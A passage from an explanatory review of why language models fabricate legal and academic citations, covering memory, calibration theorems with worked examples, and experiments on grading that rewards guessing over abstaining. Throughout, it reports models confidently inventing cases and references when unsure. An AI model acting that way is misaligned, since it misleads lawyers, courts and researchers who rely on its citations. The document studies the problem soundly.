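Some of the near misses may also be inventions. Naser's method gives 30 points to a title that shares half its words with a real one and 20 more for a matching year, so an invented reference could score 50 without a correct author. This is fairly likely in a field where many titles recombine the same technical terms. The method measures how much a reference resembles a real paper, and a model can produce that resemblance by imperfectly remembering the paper or by having learned what titles usually look like.

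Ansari studied 100 references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and classed 66 as total fabrications and 27 as partly corrupted. The references came from *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues), a list compiled by a company that sells AI-detection tools. The list left out misspellings, missing page numbers and other errors that a person might plausibly make. This removed many mild distortions, so fabrications would make up a larger share of Ansari's sample.

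Their list is also incomplete. It covers 53 papers, about 1 percent of those scanned. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found that roughly one NeurIPS 2025 paper in twenty had at least two likely hallucinated references. They counted only nonexistent works and badly wrong author lists, not errors in the year or venue. At that rate, the 5,290 accepted papers would contain more than 500 such references, so Ansari's 100 may be a small and unusual sample.

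Ansari alone classified the references, and acknowledges that the line between total fabrication and partial corruption can be unclear. One of Ansari's examples of total fabrication is a paper called "Mineclip", supposedly by Mehdi Azabou and others. An update to Shmatko and colleagues' list gives the intended reference as "Mine your own view", whose first author is Azabou. The false version kept Azabou's name and the first word of the title, so it was at least partly a distortion of a real reference.

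The studies also used different kinds of samples. Naser recorded what models produced on request. Ansari examined references that had survived writing, peer review and a company's screening, and nobody knows which models produced them. Neither percentage can be used as an estimate for case law. The two are compatible if models make both kinds of error and each study selected for a different one. The *Mata* citations seem to include both kinds, with *Zicherman* distorted and *Varghese* invented.

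Ansari also suggests that a model may accurately recall a false reference from an earlier paper. The only example is weak, because the false reference appeared in an early preprint that seems to be a version of the same NeurIPS paper and may simply have carried over. The idea still matters for case law, because rulings and news reports have printed the *Varghese* citation many times since 2023. Repetition makes text easier for a model to reproduce whether or not it is true, so newer models may reproduce that citation more reliably than those of many real cases.

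Naser's other results support the thin-memory view more directly. Titles given by only one of the ten models matched a real paper 16.5 percent of the time, compared with 95.6 percent for titles given by three or more. Results were similar when the same model received a request three times. References that appeared in only one attempt were real 28.6 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for those that appeared at least twice. Sampling should produce this pattern, since a model that hasn't memorized a reference tends to give a different one each time.

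The models also failed more often when asked for recent papers (74 percent) than for "seminal" ones (55 percent), and more often in structural engineering than in AI research. Both percentages exceed the overall 42 percent, probably because the total includes papers that models picked from lists in the prompt. The real papers they cited were unusually prominent, with medians of roughly 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, compared with typical medians of 50 to 100 in those fields.

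### Why a missing memory produces an answer

The main objection to the thin-memory view is that a missing memory explains why a model doesn't give the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one. People forget most of the cases they have read and usually don't invent replacements. The format view is open to the same objection.

Dahl and colleagues' results are good evidence for this objection. One of their questions named a real case and asked for any quotation from the opinion. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's hallucination rate was 23 percent for Supreme Court cases and zero for appeals and district court cases. It is very unlikely that GPT-3.5 could quote 10,000 obscure opinions correctly while failing on famous ones. It probably declined to answer, which the researchers counted as a non-hallucination. When they added three examples to the prompt, the rate rose to 100 percent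 at all three levels. GPT-4's rate for district court cases rose from 0.1 to 74 percent. The weights, and therefore the models' memory of the cases, were the same in both conditions. The added examples led the models to produce false quotations when they had no memory of the real text.

Naser's prompts also pushed the models to answer by requiring at least eight papers, even though the models were supposed to cite only papers they were confident existed. GPT-5-mini, which had the lowest hallucination rate at 11.4 percent, gave 3,555 references, while most of the others gave between 6,800 and 9,000. Naser suggests that it may have learned in training to cite only when confident. If so, its rate was lower partly because it left out references it was unsure of.

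Naser goes further and argues that prompts cause the problem, because the models gave no citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not ask for any. But those prompts explicitly told the models not to cite papers, so the result doesn't show how they would have responded to a neutral question.

Defenders of the thin-memory view can reply that many memories are partial. If a model has retained the volume number 516 from *Zicherman* but lost the reporter, the partial memory makes a particular wrong answer more likely. Such a gap may also be harder for the model to detect, because the name and the number are both familiar. This reply works well for distorted citations but less well for cases like *Varghese*, which have no known original.

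It is also unclear how much memory of a case is enough. The extreme example is a case that the training text cites exactly once. The proportion of facts that appear only once, called the singleton rate, is central to the argument that a well-fitted model must make some errors. Evidence from Dahl and colleagues suggests that thin memory largely determines which cases a model gets wrong, while the prompt and the model's later training strongly affect whether it answers at all.

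## Statistical fitting as the cause

One mathematical argument about why models make things up is based on facts that the training text mentions only once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves under certain assumptions that a model that predicts its training text well will sometimes state falsehoods, even if the text contains none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for the journal *Nature*.

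On the statistical view, a base model that lacks the right citation writes a wrong one because pretraining penalizes it for doing anything else. The format and thin-memory views don't explain why it does this.

### Why good prediction leads to guessing

The −log p penalty that pretraining applies to each token, added up over a whole text and averaged over all texts, is the cross-entropy loss:

L = average of −log p̂(x) over texts x from the training distribution

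Here p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to the text x. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that lawyers follow a certain phrase with a citation 95 percent of the time, and that a model cannot predict which of 1.5 million possible citations comes next. The model's average penalty in training is lowest if it gives citations a total probability of 0.95, spread across all of them. Giving citations only 0.05 and "I don't know" and similar endings 0.95 would raise that penalty by 0.9 × ln 19, or about 2.65. But a model that samples from the lower-penalty probabilities will write a citation 95 percent of the time, and nearly all of those citations will be false.

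Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to fitting the distribution of text. Their explanation doesn't depend on the model writing one token at a time, because any set of probabilities for whole documents is mathematically equivalent to a chain of next-token probabilities.

### Writing compared with classifying

The 2025 proof compares writing a valid text with judging whether a text is valid. It divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. For case citations, V would contain correct citations and any abstentions, and E would contain plausible fabricated citations. The proof assumes the training distribution contains only valid texts.

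In the "Is-It-Valid" problem, a classifier receives one text at a time and has to say whether it is valid. Half the texts come from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier if it accepts a text whenever p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Let err be the probability that the model writes an error, and err_iiv the proportion of texts that it misclassifies. Then

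err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The ratio |V|/|E| is very small when wrong answers far outnumber valid ones. The calibration term, δ, is the difference between how often the model writes texts it would accept as valid and how often those texts occur in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to misclassify a text. Each error the model accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate, because that is the probability that the classifier receives it. The model generates that same error with a probability above 1/|E|, so the error adds more than twice as much to the rate at which the model generates errors.

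The model can also reject valid texts. If the valid texts it rejects make up 30 percent of the training distribution, they add 15 percentage points to the misclassification rate. If δ is small, the model must also generate rejected texts about 30 percent of the time. Each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones total at most |V|/|E|, and errors must make up nearly all of the 30 percent.

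A model can avoid errors by being a bad predictor. One that always wrote "I don't know" would never be wrong, and neither would one that repeated training documents at random. Both are consistent with the bound because their δ is large. If 5 percent of the training texts are abstentions, the model that always abstains has a δ of 0.95.

### Why pretraining calibrates a model

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when the forecast gives a 30 percent chance of rain. The calibration term δ is a much weaker test, because it compares the model with the training distribution at a single threshold. Even a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of zero.

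Kalai and colleagues use a short calculation to show why pretraining makes δ small. Take a trained model, multiply the probability of every text it accepts by a number s, and rescale so that all the probabilities add up to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss is

dL/ds = p̂(A) − p(A),

where A is the set of accepted texts, p̂(A) is how often the model writes them, and p(A) is how often they occur in the training distribution. The size of this slope is exactly δ. If a model writes accepted texts 70 percent of the time and the training distribution has them 60 percent of the time, the slope is 0.10, and making s slightly smaller than 1 would reduce the loss. Training that reaches a minimum therefore leaves δ close to zero, as long as the model is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment.

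The calculation uses the average loss over the whole distribution, including text outside the training sample. A model that memorized its training sample could have a very low loss on that sample but a large δ, so how well the argument applies depends on how well the model predicts new text.

The best-known evidence on calibration comes from GPT-4. In 2023 OpenAI compared the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The two matched closely for the base model and much less well after post-training with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards. Kalai and Vempala reprint the charts but point out that choosing among four options is different from generating a statement.

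*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured whether a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer, however worded, matched how often that answer was right. It tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama models, on four sets of questions. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Post-training or letting a base model reason before it answered could break this calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) similarly found that training open models to follow instructions made them overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

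A poorly calibrated model can still make many errors. The bound implies only that a model must have a large δ if it makes no errors but misclassifies many texts. Post-training might move probability from guesses to "I don't know", which would prevent errors, or concentrate it on one guess, which would only make the model more confident. Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", meaning miscalibrated because they don't guess. They say post-training hasn't achieved this because of how developers grade models.

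### Estimating what the training text leaves out

Calculating the bound requires knowing how often the model would misclassify a text. For facts that follow no pattern, this rate depends on how many are absent from the training text. The missing mass is the probability that the next example drawn from the same source as a sample will contain a fact that is not in the sample.

In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the missing mass, which is the chance that the next example contains a fact not yet seen in the sample. The estimate is the share of examples whose fact appears exactly once. If a sample of ten citations has five to one case, three to another, and one each to two more, then two of the ten are to cases cited only once, and the chance that the next citation is to a new case is about 20 percent. The reason is that if one of the ten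 is picked at random, there is a 20 percent chance that none of the other nine cites the same case. With a million examples, the estimate is within about 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass with 99 percent confidence.

Kalai and colleagues apply this method to what they call Arbitrary Facts. They make these assumptions:

- Prompts come from one fixed distribution, which is the same in training and in use.
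- Each prompt has a set of possible answers, of which exactly one is correct. Chance picks the correct answer, with equal probability for each and independently for every prompt.
- The training text responds to each prompt with either the correct answer or "I don't know", in proportions that can differ between prompts. It never gives a wrong answer.
- There is only one way to write each answer.

"I don't know" always counts as valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that the training text answers exactly once, leaving out abstentions, divided by N, the number of training examples. Whatever the training method, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

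err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. The fraction containing N is the sampling term, which allows for the luck of which examples ended up in the training text.

The proof relies mainly on the fact that training reveals nothing about the answer to a prompt that the training text never answers. The answer can therefore be treated as if it were chosen at random after training. Whichever answers the model classifies as valid, its expected misclassification rate on such a prompt is one half. The bound doubles this rate to one, so these prompts contribute their full share of the missing mass to the bound. The singleton rate estimates the missing mass.

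The guaranteed errors therefore come from facts that the training text never states. Singletons only help to estimate how common those facts are, and nothing in the theorem prevents a model from learning a fact that it saw once. Kalai and colleagues prove this by describing a method that memorizes every answer in the training text. For all other prompts it abstains as often as the text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and with at least 99 percent probability its error rate is no more than

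sr − sr/(M + 1) + 13/√N,

where M is the largest number of wrong answers to any prompt. These assumptions therefore can't support a bound much above the singleton rate. Real models also get wrong many facts that they have seen, so their error rates can be much higher.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each prompt is the name of a case, and the answer is a volume and first page in a reporter with 1,000 volumes of 1,500 pages. That makes 1.5 million possible answers, all but one wrong. In a training text with a million examples, 200,000 are the only citation to their case, so the singleton rate is 0.2.

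The term 2/m is about 0.000001 and can be ignored. The table gives the rest of the bound for different amounts of training text.

| Training examples | Sampling term | Lower bound on the error rate, less δ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | None (below zero) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.082 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.185 |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.195 |

If the singleton rate is 0.2, a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 8 percent of the time with a million examples and at least 18.5 percent of the time with 100 million. The minimum rises because the theorem's bound gets tighter, not because more data makes the model worse. The sampling term, which is subtracted from the singleton rate, shrinks because its numerator grows only from about 118 to 146 while its denominator, √N, grows from 1,000 to 10,000. With fewer than about 300,000 examples, the sampling term is larger than the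 singleton rate, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate.

Most of the sampling term comes from a loose estimate in the proof, where Kalai and colleagues replace two smaller quantities with one simpler but larger expression. With a million examples, the two quantities add up to about 0.039, and using them directly would raise the lower bound from 0.08 to 0.16. The memorizing method's error rate would be at most 0.213, so the lowest error rate a calibrated model could achieve is probably close to 0.2 in both cases.

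The singleton rate is a share of training examples, so it can be much lower than the share of cases that appear only once. If a text cites 100 cases a total of 1,000 times, and 20 of those cases appear only once, then 20% of the cases are singletons but the singleton rate is 2%.

### How well case citations fit the assumptions

The theorem fits the first page of a case well because the page number is nearly arbitrary. It fits the volume, court and year less well because they are partly predictable. A model that can work out the year and court may have only 300 first pages to choose from, but the theorem still applies to that choice, and the term 2/m rises only to about 0.007. The term becomes a problem when a question has few possible answers. If the prompts include questions about which of 13 appeals courts decided a case, m is 12 and 2/m is 0.17, nearly as large as the singleton rate in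 the example.

Some of the other assumptions are clearly false for case law. One case can have several correct citations, as *Zicherman* does, and real briefs contain mistakes. Kalai and colleagues expect both departures to raise the error rate.

A more serious difficulty is that singletons may be rare among citations. Kalai and Vempala mention the lawyers in *Mata* in their introduction, but they conclude that their theorem probably doesn't explain invented references to books and articles. Authors and institutions publicize their work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on a CV and in several indexes. If nearly every reference appears more than once, the missing mass is small and calibration doesn't require a model to invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may instead lack the capacity to store so many references along with everything else.

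The same may be true of published court opinions. In the previous section's invented figures for F.3d, 140,000 opinions receive 2.8 million citations, and all but the most-cited 1 percent average about ten each. If the counts for those ordinary cases follow a geometric distribution, a common skewed pattern, about 11,000 cases have exactly one citation, for a singleton rate of about 0.4 percent. The sampling term for 2.8 million examples is larger, at 7.4 percent, so the theorem does not guarantee that a model will make any errors.

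Decisions that never appear in a numbered volume probably have a much higher singleton rate, because other courts seldom cite them. The theorem assumes that prompts have the same distribution in training and in use, but lawyers may ask about obscure cases more often than the training text mentions them. If users ask more about cases the text leaves out, the error rate can exceed the singleton rate.

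The classification bound still applies when singletons are rare, because it holds whatever the reason a model can't tell valid texts from errors. Limited capacity is one such reason. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from the two before it. Such a model can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the word "She" or "He" is too far back. If the two are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however often both sentences appear in the training text. A model that has seen a citation ten times without retaining it is in a similar position. Weak memory of citations makes it misclassify them, and calibration then makes it write false ones, so the two explanations are largely complementary.

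Lawyers often ask for any case that supports a point, which doesn't fit the Arbitrary Facts assumptions because many answers would be valid. The classification bound allows for multiple valid answers. Its |V|/|E| term becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. If 1,000 real cases support the point and there are 1.5 million wrong citations, the ratio is only about 0.0007. But the link to singletons no longer holds, because the model can answer with a famous case it has seen thousands of times.

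The theorem from 2024 suits this kind of request better. It has no prompts and treats the model as a source of statements, any number of which can be true. Kalai and Vempala assume that each document states at most one fact and that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

hallucination rate ≥ sr − miscalibration − 300 × (facts/falsehoods) − 7/√n,

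where n is the number of training documents and sr is the share of them whose fact appears exactly once. The miscalibration term is stricter than δ because it compares the model with the training distribution in many probability ranges instead of at one threshold.

Suppose a lawyer asks for a citation, and 5 percent of the citations that legal writers give in that situation are to cases the training text never cites. A calibrated model will also give citations it has never seen roughly 5 percent of the time, and it has no way to pick the real ones. It could avoid these errors by citing only familiar cases, but it would then cite obscure cases less often than lawyers do and would no longer be calibrated. GPT-4.1 may have done something like this in Niimi's test, where it mostly chose well-known papers.

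Some prompts leave no room for abstention, such as Naser's requirement to list at least eight papers. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* covers the case in which the one correct answer is the only valid response. If every prompt has at least C possible answers, there is some threshold for which

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × err_iiv.

This bound has no calibration term, so a model that doesn't know the answer and isn't allowed to abstain will make errors no matter how its developers adjust its probabilities.

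### Experiments on singletons and calibration

No one can test the theorem directly on the leading commercial models, because their developers don't publish the training data. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, instead trained small models on data they controlled. Their simplest models were bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. The training data consisted of 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. The researchers could set the singleton rate anywhere from near 0 to 100 percent by changing how often records repeated.

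As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 50 percent. This is consistent with the theorem because the bound is the singleton rate minus miscalibration, and miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns tried to turn the bound into an exact formula, but the coefficients varied too much between models and datasets, so they recommend using the bound as a qualitative guide.

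The researchers then deliberately made the models miscalibrated. In one test, giving extra weight to 312 of 5,000 training records cut the hallucination rate by half in some cases, although the singleton rate stayed the same. The extra weight shifted probability toward records the model had seen and away from the uncertain combinations that produced most of the false records.

The researchers ran the experiment again on four small language models from 2019, fine-tuned on invented biographies. Using training data with a singleton rate of about 28 percent, they repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of training. T5-Small's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40 percent. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving that accuracy slowly.

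The results for GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, were weaker. Repeating examples late in training made hallucinations more common, and repeating them early reduced hallucinations by only 8 to 10 percent. In legal research, a model trained this way might also produce the repeated cases whether or not they were relevant, a risk that Miao and Kearns raise for repeated facts in general. Still, the experiment shows that the singleton rate doesn't determine the hallucination rate on its own, and that some kinds of miscalibration can reduce hallucinations.

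### Hallucination without calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. In their framework, all the training data is true, so a model that never innovates can't hallucinate. They prove that a model that does innovate will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

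Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and U the number of statements absent from the training data. For any chosen failure probability q between K/U and 1, with probability at least 1 − q,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(qU)).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 140,000 real cases and 1.5 million possible volume-and-page combinations. That gives 210 billion ways to pair a case name with a volume and page. With q set at 0.01, at least 99.99 percent of the model's innovation is false, regardless of its calibration.

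The bound based on innovation doesn't weaken as the training data grows. Kalai and Vempala's earlier work includes a version of their theorem with weaker assumptions, in which one of the subtracted terms grows with the number of training documents. With enough documents, that version no longer guarantees any hallucination, which might suggest that more data could eliminate it. More data can still help by leaving fewer facts unseen, but under the innovation bound, any model that continues to innovate will continue to hallucinate.

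Das and Srivastava also derive a bound from the missing mass, but it is too weak to be useful here. It divides the missing mass by K + 1, so with K = 140,000 cases, a missing mass of 20 percent guarantees a hallucination rate of at least about 0.0001 percent, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

Their experiments are small. When they repeated the test with simple models and made-up biographical records, every new record was false. They also trained models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked a person and four language models whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed this test closely tracked the innovation rate. The test measured whether the text made sense as a review, so it provides little evidence about factual errors.

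The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for pairing a case name with a first page, but a model can often infer the year from the volume, so it can write a correct citation it has never seen in that exact form. The framework also omits feedback about which new statements are true. Das and Srivastava suggest that such feedback could reduce hallucination in a model that still innovates.

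## Rewards for answering as the cause

According to the fourth explanation, models rarely admit that they can't recall a citation because post-training and the standard tests of AI models give no credit for "I don't know". A guess sometimes earns a point, so models learn to give a citation even when they can't recall one.

Kalai and colleagues, who also developed the statistical argument, compare models to students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. They cite two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. Yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, so a ranking by accuracy would put it first.

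In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues also checked how ten popular benchmarks score a model for declining to answer, and nine gave no credit. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so the scores can shape a model even if it isn't trained on the benchmarks. This influence is plausible, but the paper doesn't trace how any commercial model came to guess.

### Why a guess beats an abstention

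Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. A question has k possible answers, and at least one of them is right. Let p(i) be the probability that answer i is right, given everything the model has to go on. Then

p(1) + p(2) + … + p(k) ≥ 1,

so the largest of these probabilities is at least 1/k. A model that gives the likeliest answer scores at least 1/k on average, while a model that abstains scores 0. Guessing is the better choice however unsure the model is.

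The proof doesn't show how much better guessing scores than abstaining. If a model has partly memorized a case and has a one-in-four chance of citing it correctly, an attempt earns a quarter of a point on average. A blind guess among 1.5 million combinations of volume and page earns less than a millionth of a point on average. And if no court has ruled the way the user hopes, a grader that credits only real supporting cases gives both a guess and an abstention zero. For rewards to explain wholly invented cases, the tendency to guess must carry over from questions where guessing raises the expected score to questions where it adds little or nothing.

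### Penalties for wrong answers

A grader can make abstention worthwhile by subtracting points for errors. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1−t), where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. An answer with probability p of being right then scores, on average,

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model gains by answering only if it is more than t sure. The table applies the rule to a model that is 30 percent sure of a citation.

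| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Answer |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.07 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | Abstain |

The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula yields 3, the figure in the 2026 version. With a penalty of 2, answering raises the expected score whenever confidence is above two-thirds, so a model that was 70 percent sure would gain by answering, despite the instruction to answer only above 75 percent.

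Nobody has established the right threshold for legal research. Demir tries counting a wrong citation as 1, 5 or 10 times as bad as an unnecessary check by a person, but knows of no empirical estimate of this ratio. Using those figures as penalties in this rule would put the threshold at 50, 83 or 91 percent.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, as many human exams do. They first tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 44 to 14 percent of questions and right answers from 49 to 42 percent. The safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out.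 When the scoring subtracted 1 for each error, the safeguard raised all four models' scores.

Telling the models about the penalty also helped. Without the safeguard, and with a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. But when Kalai and colleagues announced penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

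### Requests for legal authority

In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) tested how models respond when a lawyer asks for cases. They used language models to turn each of 1,000 U.S. court opinions from the past decade into questions that a lawyer might ask. They then put the questions to 21 models from 2025 or earlier, without search.

In one task, a model had to recover the cases that the original opinion cited. In another, it received two to four of those citations and had to supply the rest. The score combines the share of the model's citations that match the opinion's list and the share of the list that the model found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest scores on both tasks, with 6.80 and 6.35 out of 100.

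The researchers also examined the failed responses, meaning those that scored 40 or less on these two tasks and on a third, which asked the model to identify a case from an anonymous summary of its facts. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94 percent of these responses named at least one specific case or citation. The exception was GPT-5-mini, at 89 percent.

These percentages are not fabrication rates, because a real and relevant case counts as a miss if the original opinion didn't cite it. One question concerned a car search in New Jersey, and its reference list includes at least ten New Jersey decisions. A model that named a real car-search decision outside that list would get no credit. The matching also compares the citations themselves. Another list includes 135 S. Ct. 1609, the commercial reporter's citation for *Rodriguez v. United States*, so a model that gave only the official citation,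 575 U.S. 348, would get no credit.

Chen, Yin and Zhou had reviewers examine a sample of the unmatched citations and sort them into four groups:

- authorities that don't exist or that nobody could verify
- wrong citations to real authorities
- real authorities that don't answer the question
- real authorities that may be relevant but are absent from the opinion

The audit confirms that a miss can mean several things. It doesn't report how many misses fell into each group, so it doesn't show how often a miss was a fabrication.

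The prompt may also have discouraged the models from declining to answer. It told each model to act as a legal research expert and list the relevant citations or cases directly, so a model that named cases was partly following instructions.

The complaint about accuracy tests also applies to the benchmark, even though it was designed to expose unreliable citations. When a model had to identify a case from its facts, the grader, itself a language model, gave 2 points out of 5 for a wrong case and 0 for no answer. Eighteen of the 21 models scored between 34 and 44 out of 100 on this task, about what a model would get by naming a wrong case every time.

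### Telling models to abstain

If guessing is partly a choice about when to answer, an instruction should be able to change it. Chen, Yin and Zhou added a paragraph to the prompts for the first two tasks, instructing the model not to guess if it was uncertain of the exact citation and to say that it couldn't verify one. They tested three small open models on 9,798 questions each.

The share of failures that named a case fell from 100 to 63 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 90 to 70 percent for Qwen3-14B, and only from 100 to 98 percent for Mistral 7B. The instruction made two of the models answer less often, but it didn't make any of them better at finding the right cases, and no more than 0.1 percent of responses were correct under either prompt. This fits the view that rewards for answering cause made-up citations, but it doesn't show that rewards produced the original tendency to answer.

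Instructions like this can also suppress correct answers. The legal test could hardly detect this effect because the models had almost no correct answers to lose. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured it on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. When asked directly, GPT-5 mini answered 97 percent of the questions, and 53 percent of its answers were false. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29 percent, and 22 percent of those answers were false. The researchers then asked for a best guess on every question it had declined and found that the model had withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

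Researchers asked GPT-5 mini how confident it was, gave it principles such as truthfulness and humility, and told it that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0.4. With this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 70 percent. The model answered 56 percent of the questions and withheld only 19 percent of its correct answers, but 36 percent of the answers it gave were false.

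### Choosing a holding when none is right

Demir tested more directly how readily a model commits to an answer. Demir used CaseHOLD, the test in which Arvin had a model match court passages with holdings, but added "none of these" to the five options. For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, making "none of these" the right answer.

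Six generative models still picked a holding for 38 to 86 percent of those 1,670 passages. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate and GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, had the highest. For one passage that discussed remedies and cited *In re Bernal*, all six models chose a substitute holding about a remedy that someone had sought too late.

Demir's test is multiple choice, and every option was a real holding from a real case. Models erred by matching a holding to the wrong citation, not by inventing a case. The test shows that models tend to choose the closest option instead of rejecting them all. A model that writes a citation from memory faces a similar decision, but it must also produce the name and numbers itself. A high error rate on the test therefore doesn't measure how often models fabricate cases.

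Demir also tested four "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious was Jev, which its developer, TypeSafe, trained with rewards for probabilities that match outcomes. Jev picked a wrong holding in 30 percent of the passages where no option was correct. It also chose "none of these" in 26 percent of the passages where the correct holding was an option, while every generative model did so in fewer than 8 percent. Jev's caution may come from its rewards, but TypeSafe hasn't published the details of its training. Returning probabilities doesn't by itself make a model cautious. Another decision model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, picked a wrong holding 61 percent of the time.

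### Changing the rewards

Experiments that change a model's rewards and measure the effect provide better evidence about causes than tests of finished models. *Better Call Reward* rewarded Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, for text that looked like legal writing. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, gave citations the most weight, and did not depend on whether the answer was right.

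On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, this training produced the nearly elevenfold rise in citation patterns mentioned earlier. The average response also grew from 107 to 193 words, but citations per word still rose about sixfold, so length alone can't explain the increase. The share of responses containing the required yes or no fell from 90 to 11 percent, probably in part because longer responses hit the length limit before giving an answer.

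*Better Call Reward* therefore shows that a reward can make a model cite more when nothing checks the citations. The evidence comes from one training run of one small model, with a reward the researchers designed to be bad. It doesn't show that commercial developers reward citations this way. The researchers suggest counting only citations that match an entry in a case database, which would remove the reward for invented citations.

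In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of right-or-wrong grading. They trained two open models on factual questions, using a method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In one version, a right answer scored 1 and everything else scored −1, so training favored neither a false answer nor "I don't know" over the other. In the other version, an abstention scored 0, which was higher than a false answer but lower than a right one.

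The table shows averages over four sets of questions that the models answered without search. The starting models had already been through ordinary post-training.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abstention scores 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
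| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, abstention scores 0 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Right-or-wrong grading nearly eliminated abstention in both models, as the proof implies. It also increased the number of right answers, so developers might want to use it. Compared with right-or-wrong grading, giving abstention a score of 0 cut wrong answers by about two-thirds for Llama and four-fifths for Qwen, but it also led to about 6 fewer right answers per 100 questions for Llama and 10 fewer for Qwen.

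Wei and colleagues found that the tendency to guess also carried over to a set of questions they selected because almost no method answered them correctly, even with search results in the prompt. The Llama model trained with right-or-wrong grading gave a false answer to nearly all of these questions, while the one given a reward of 0 for abstaining declined to answer 84.5 percent of them. Rewards for answering could explain wholly invented cases only if guessing transfers in this way, but none of the questions asked for case citations.

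### What abstention costs

The reward for abstaining determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention r, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tested three values of r with Llama on one set of questions, this time with search results.

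| Score for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
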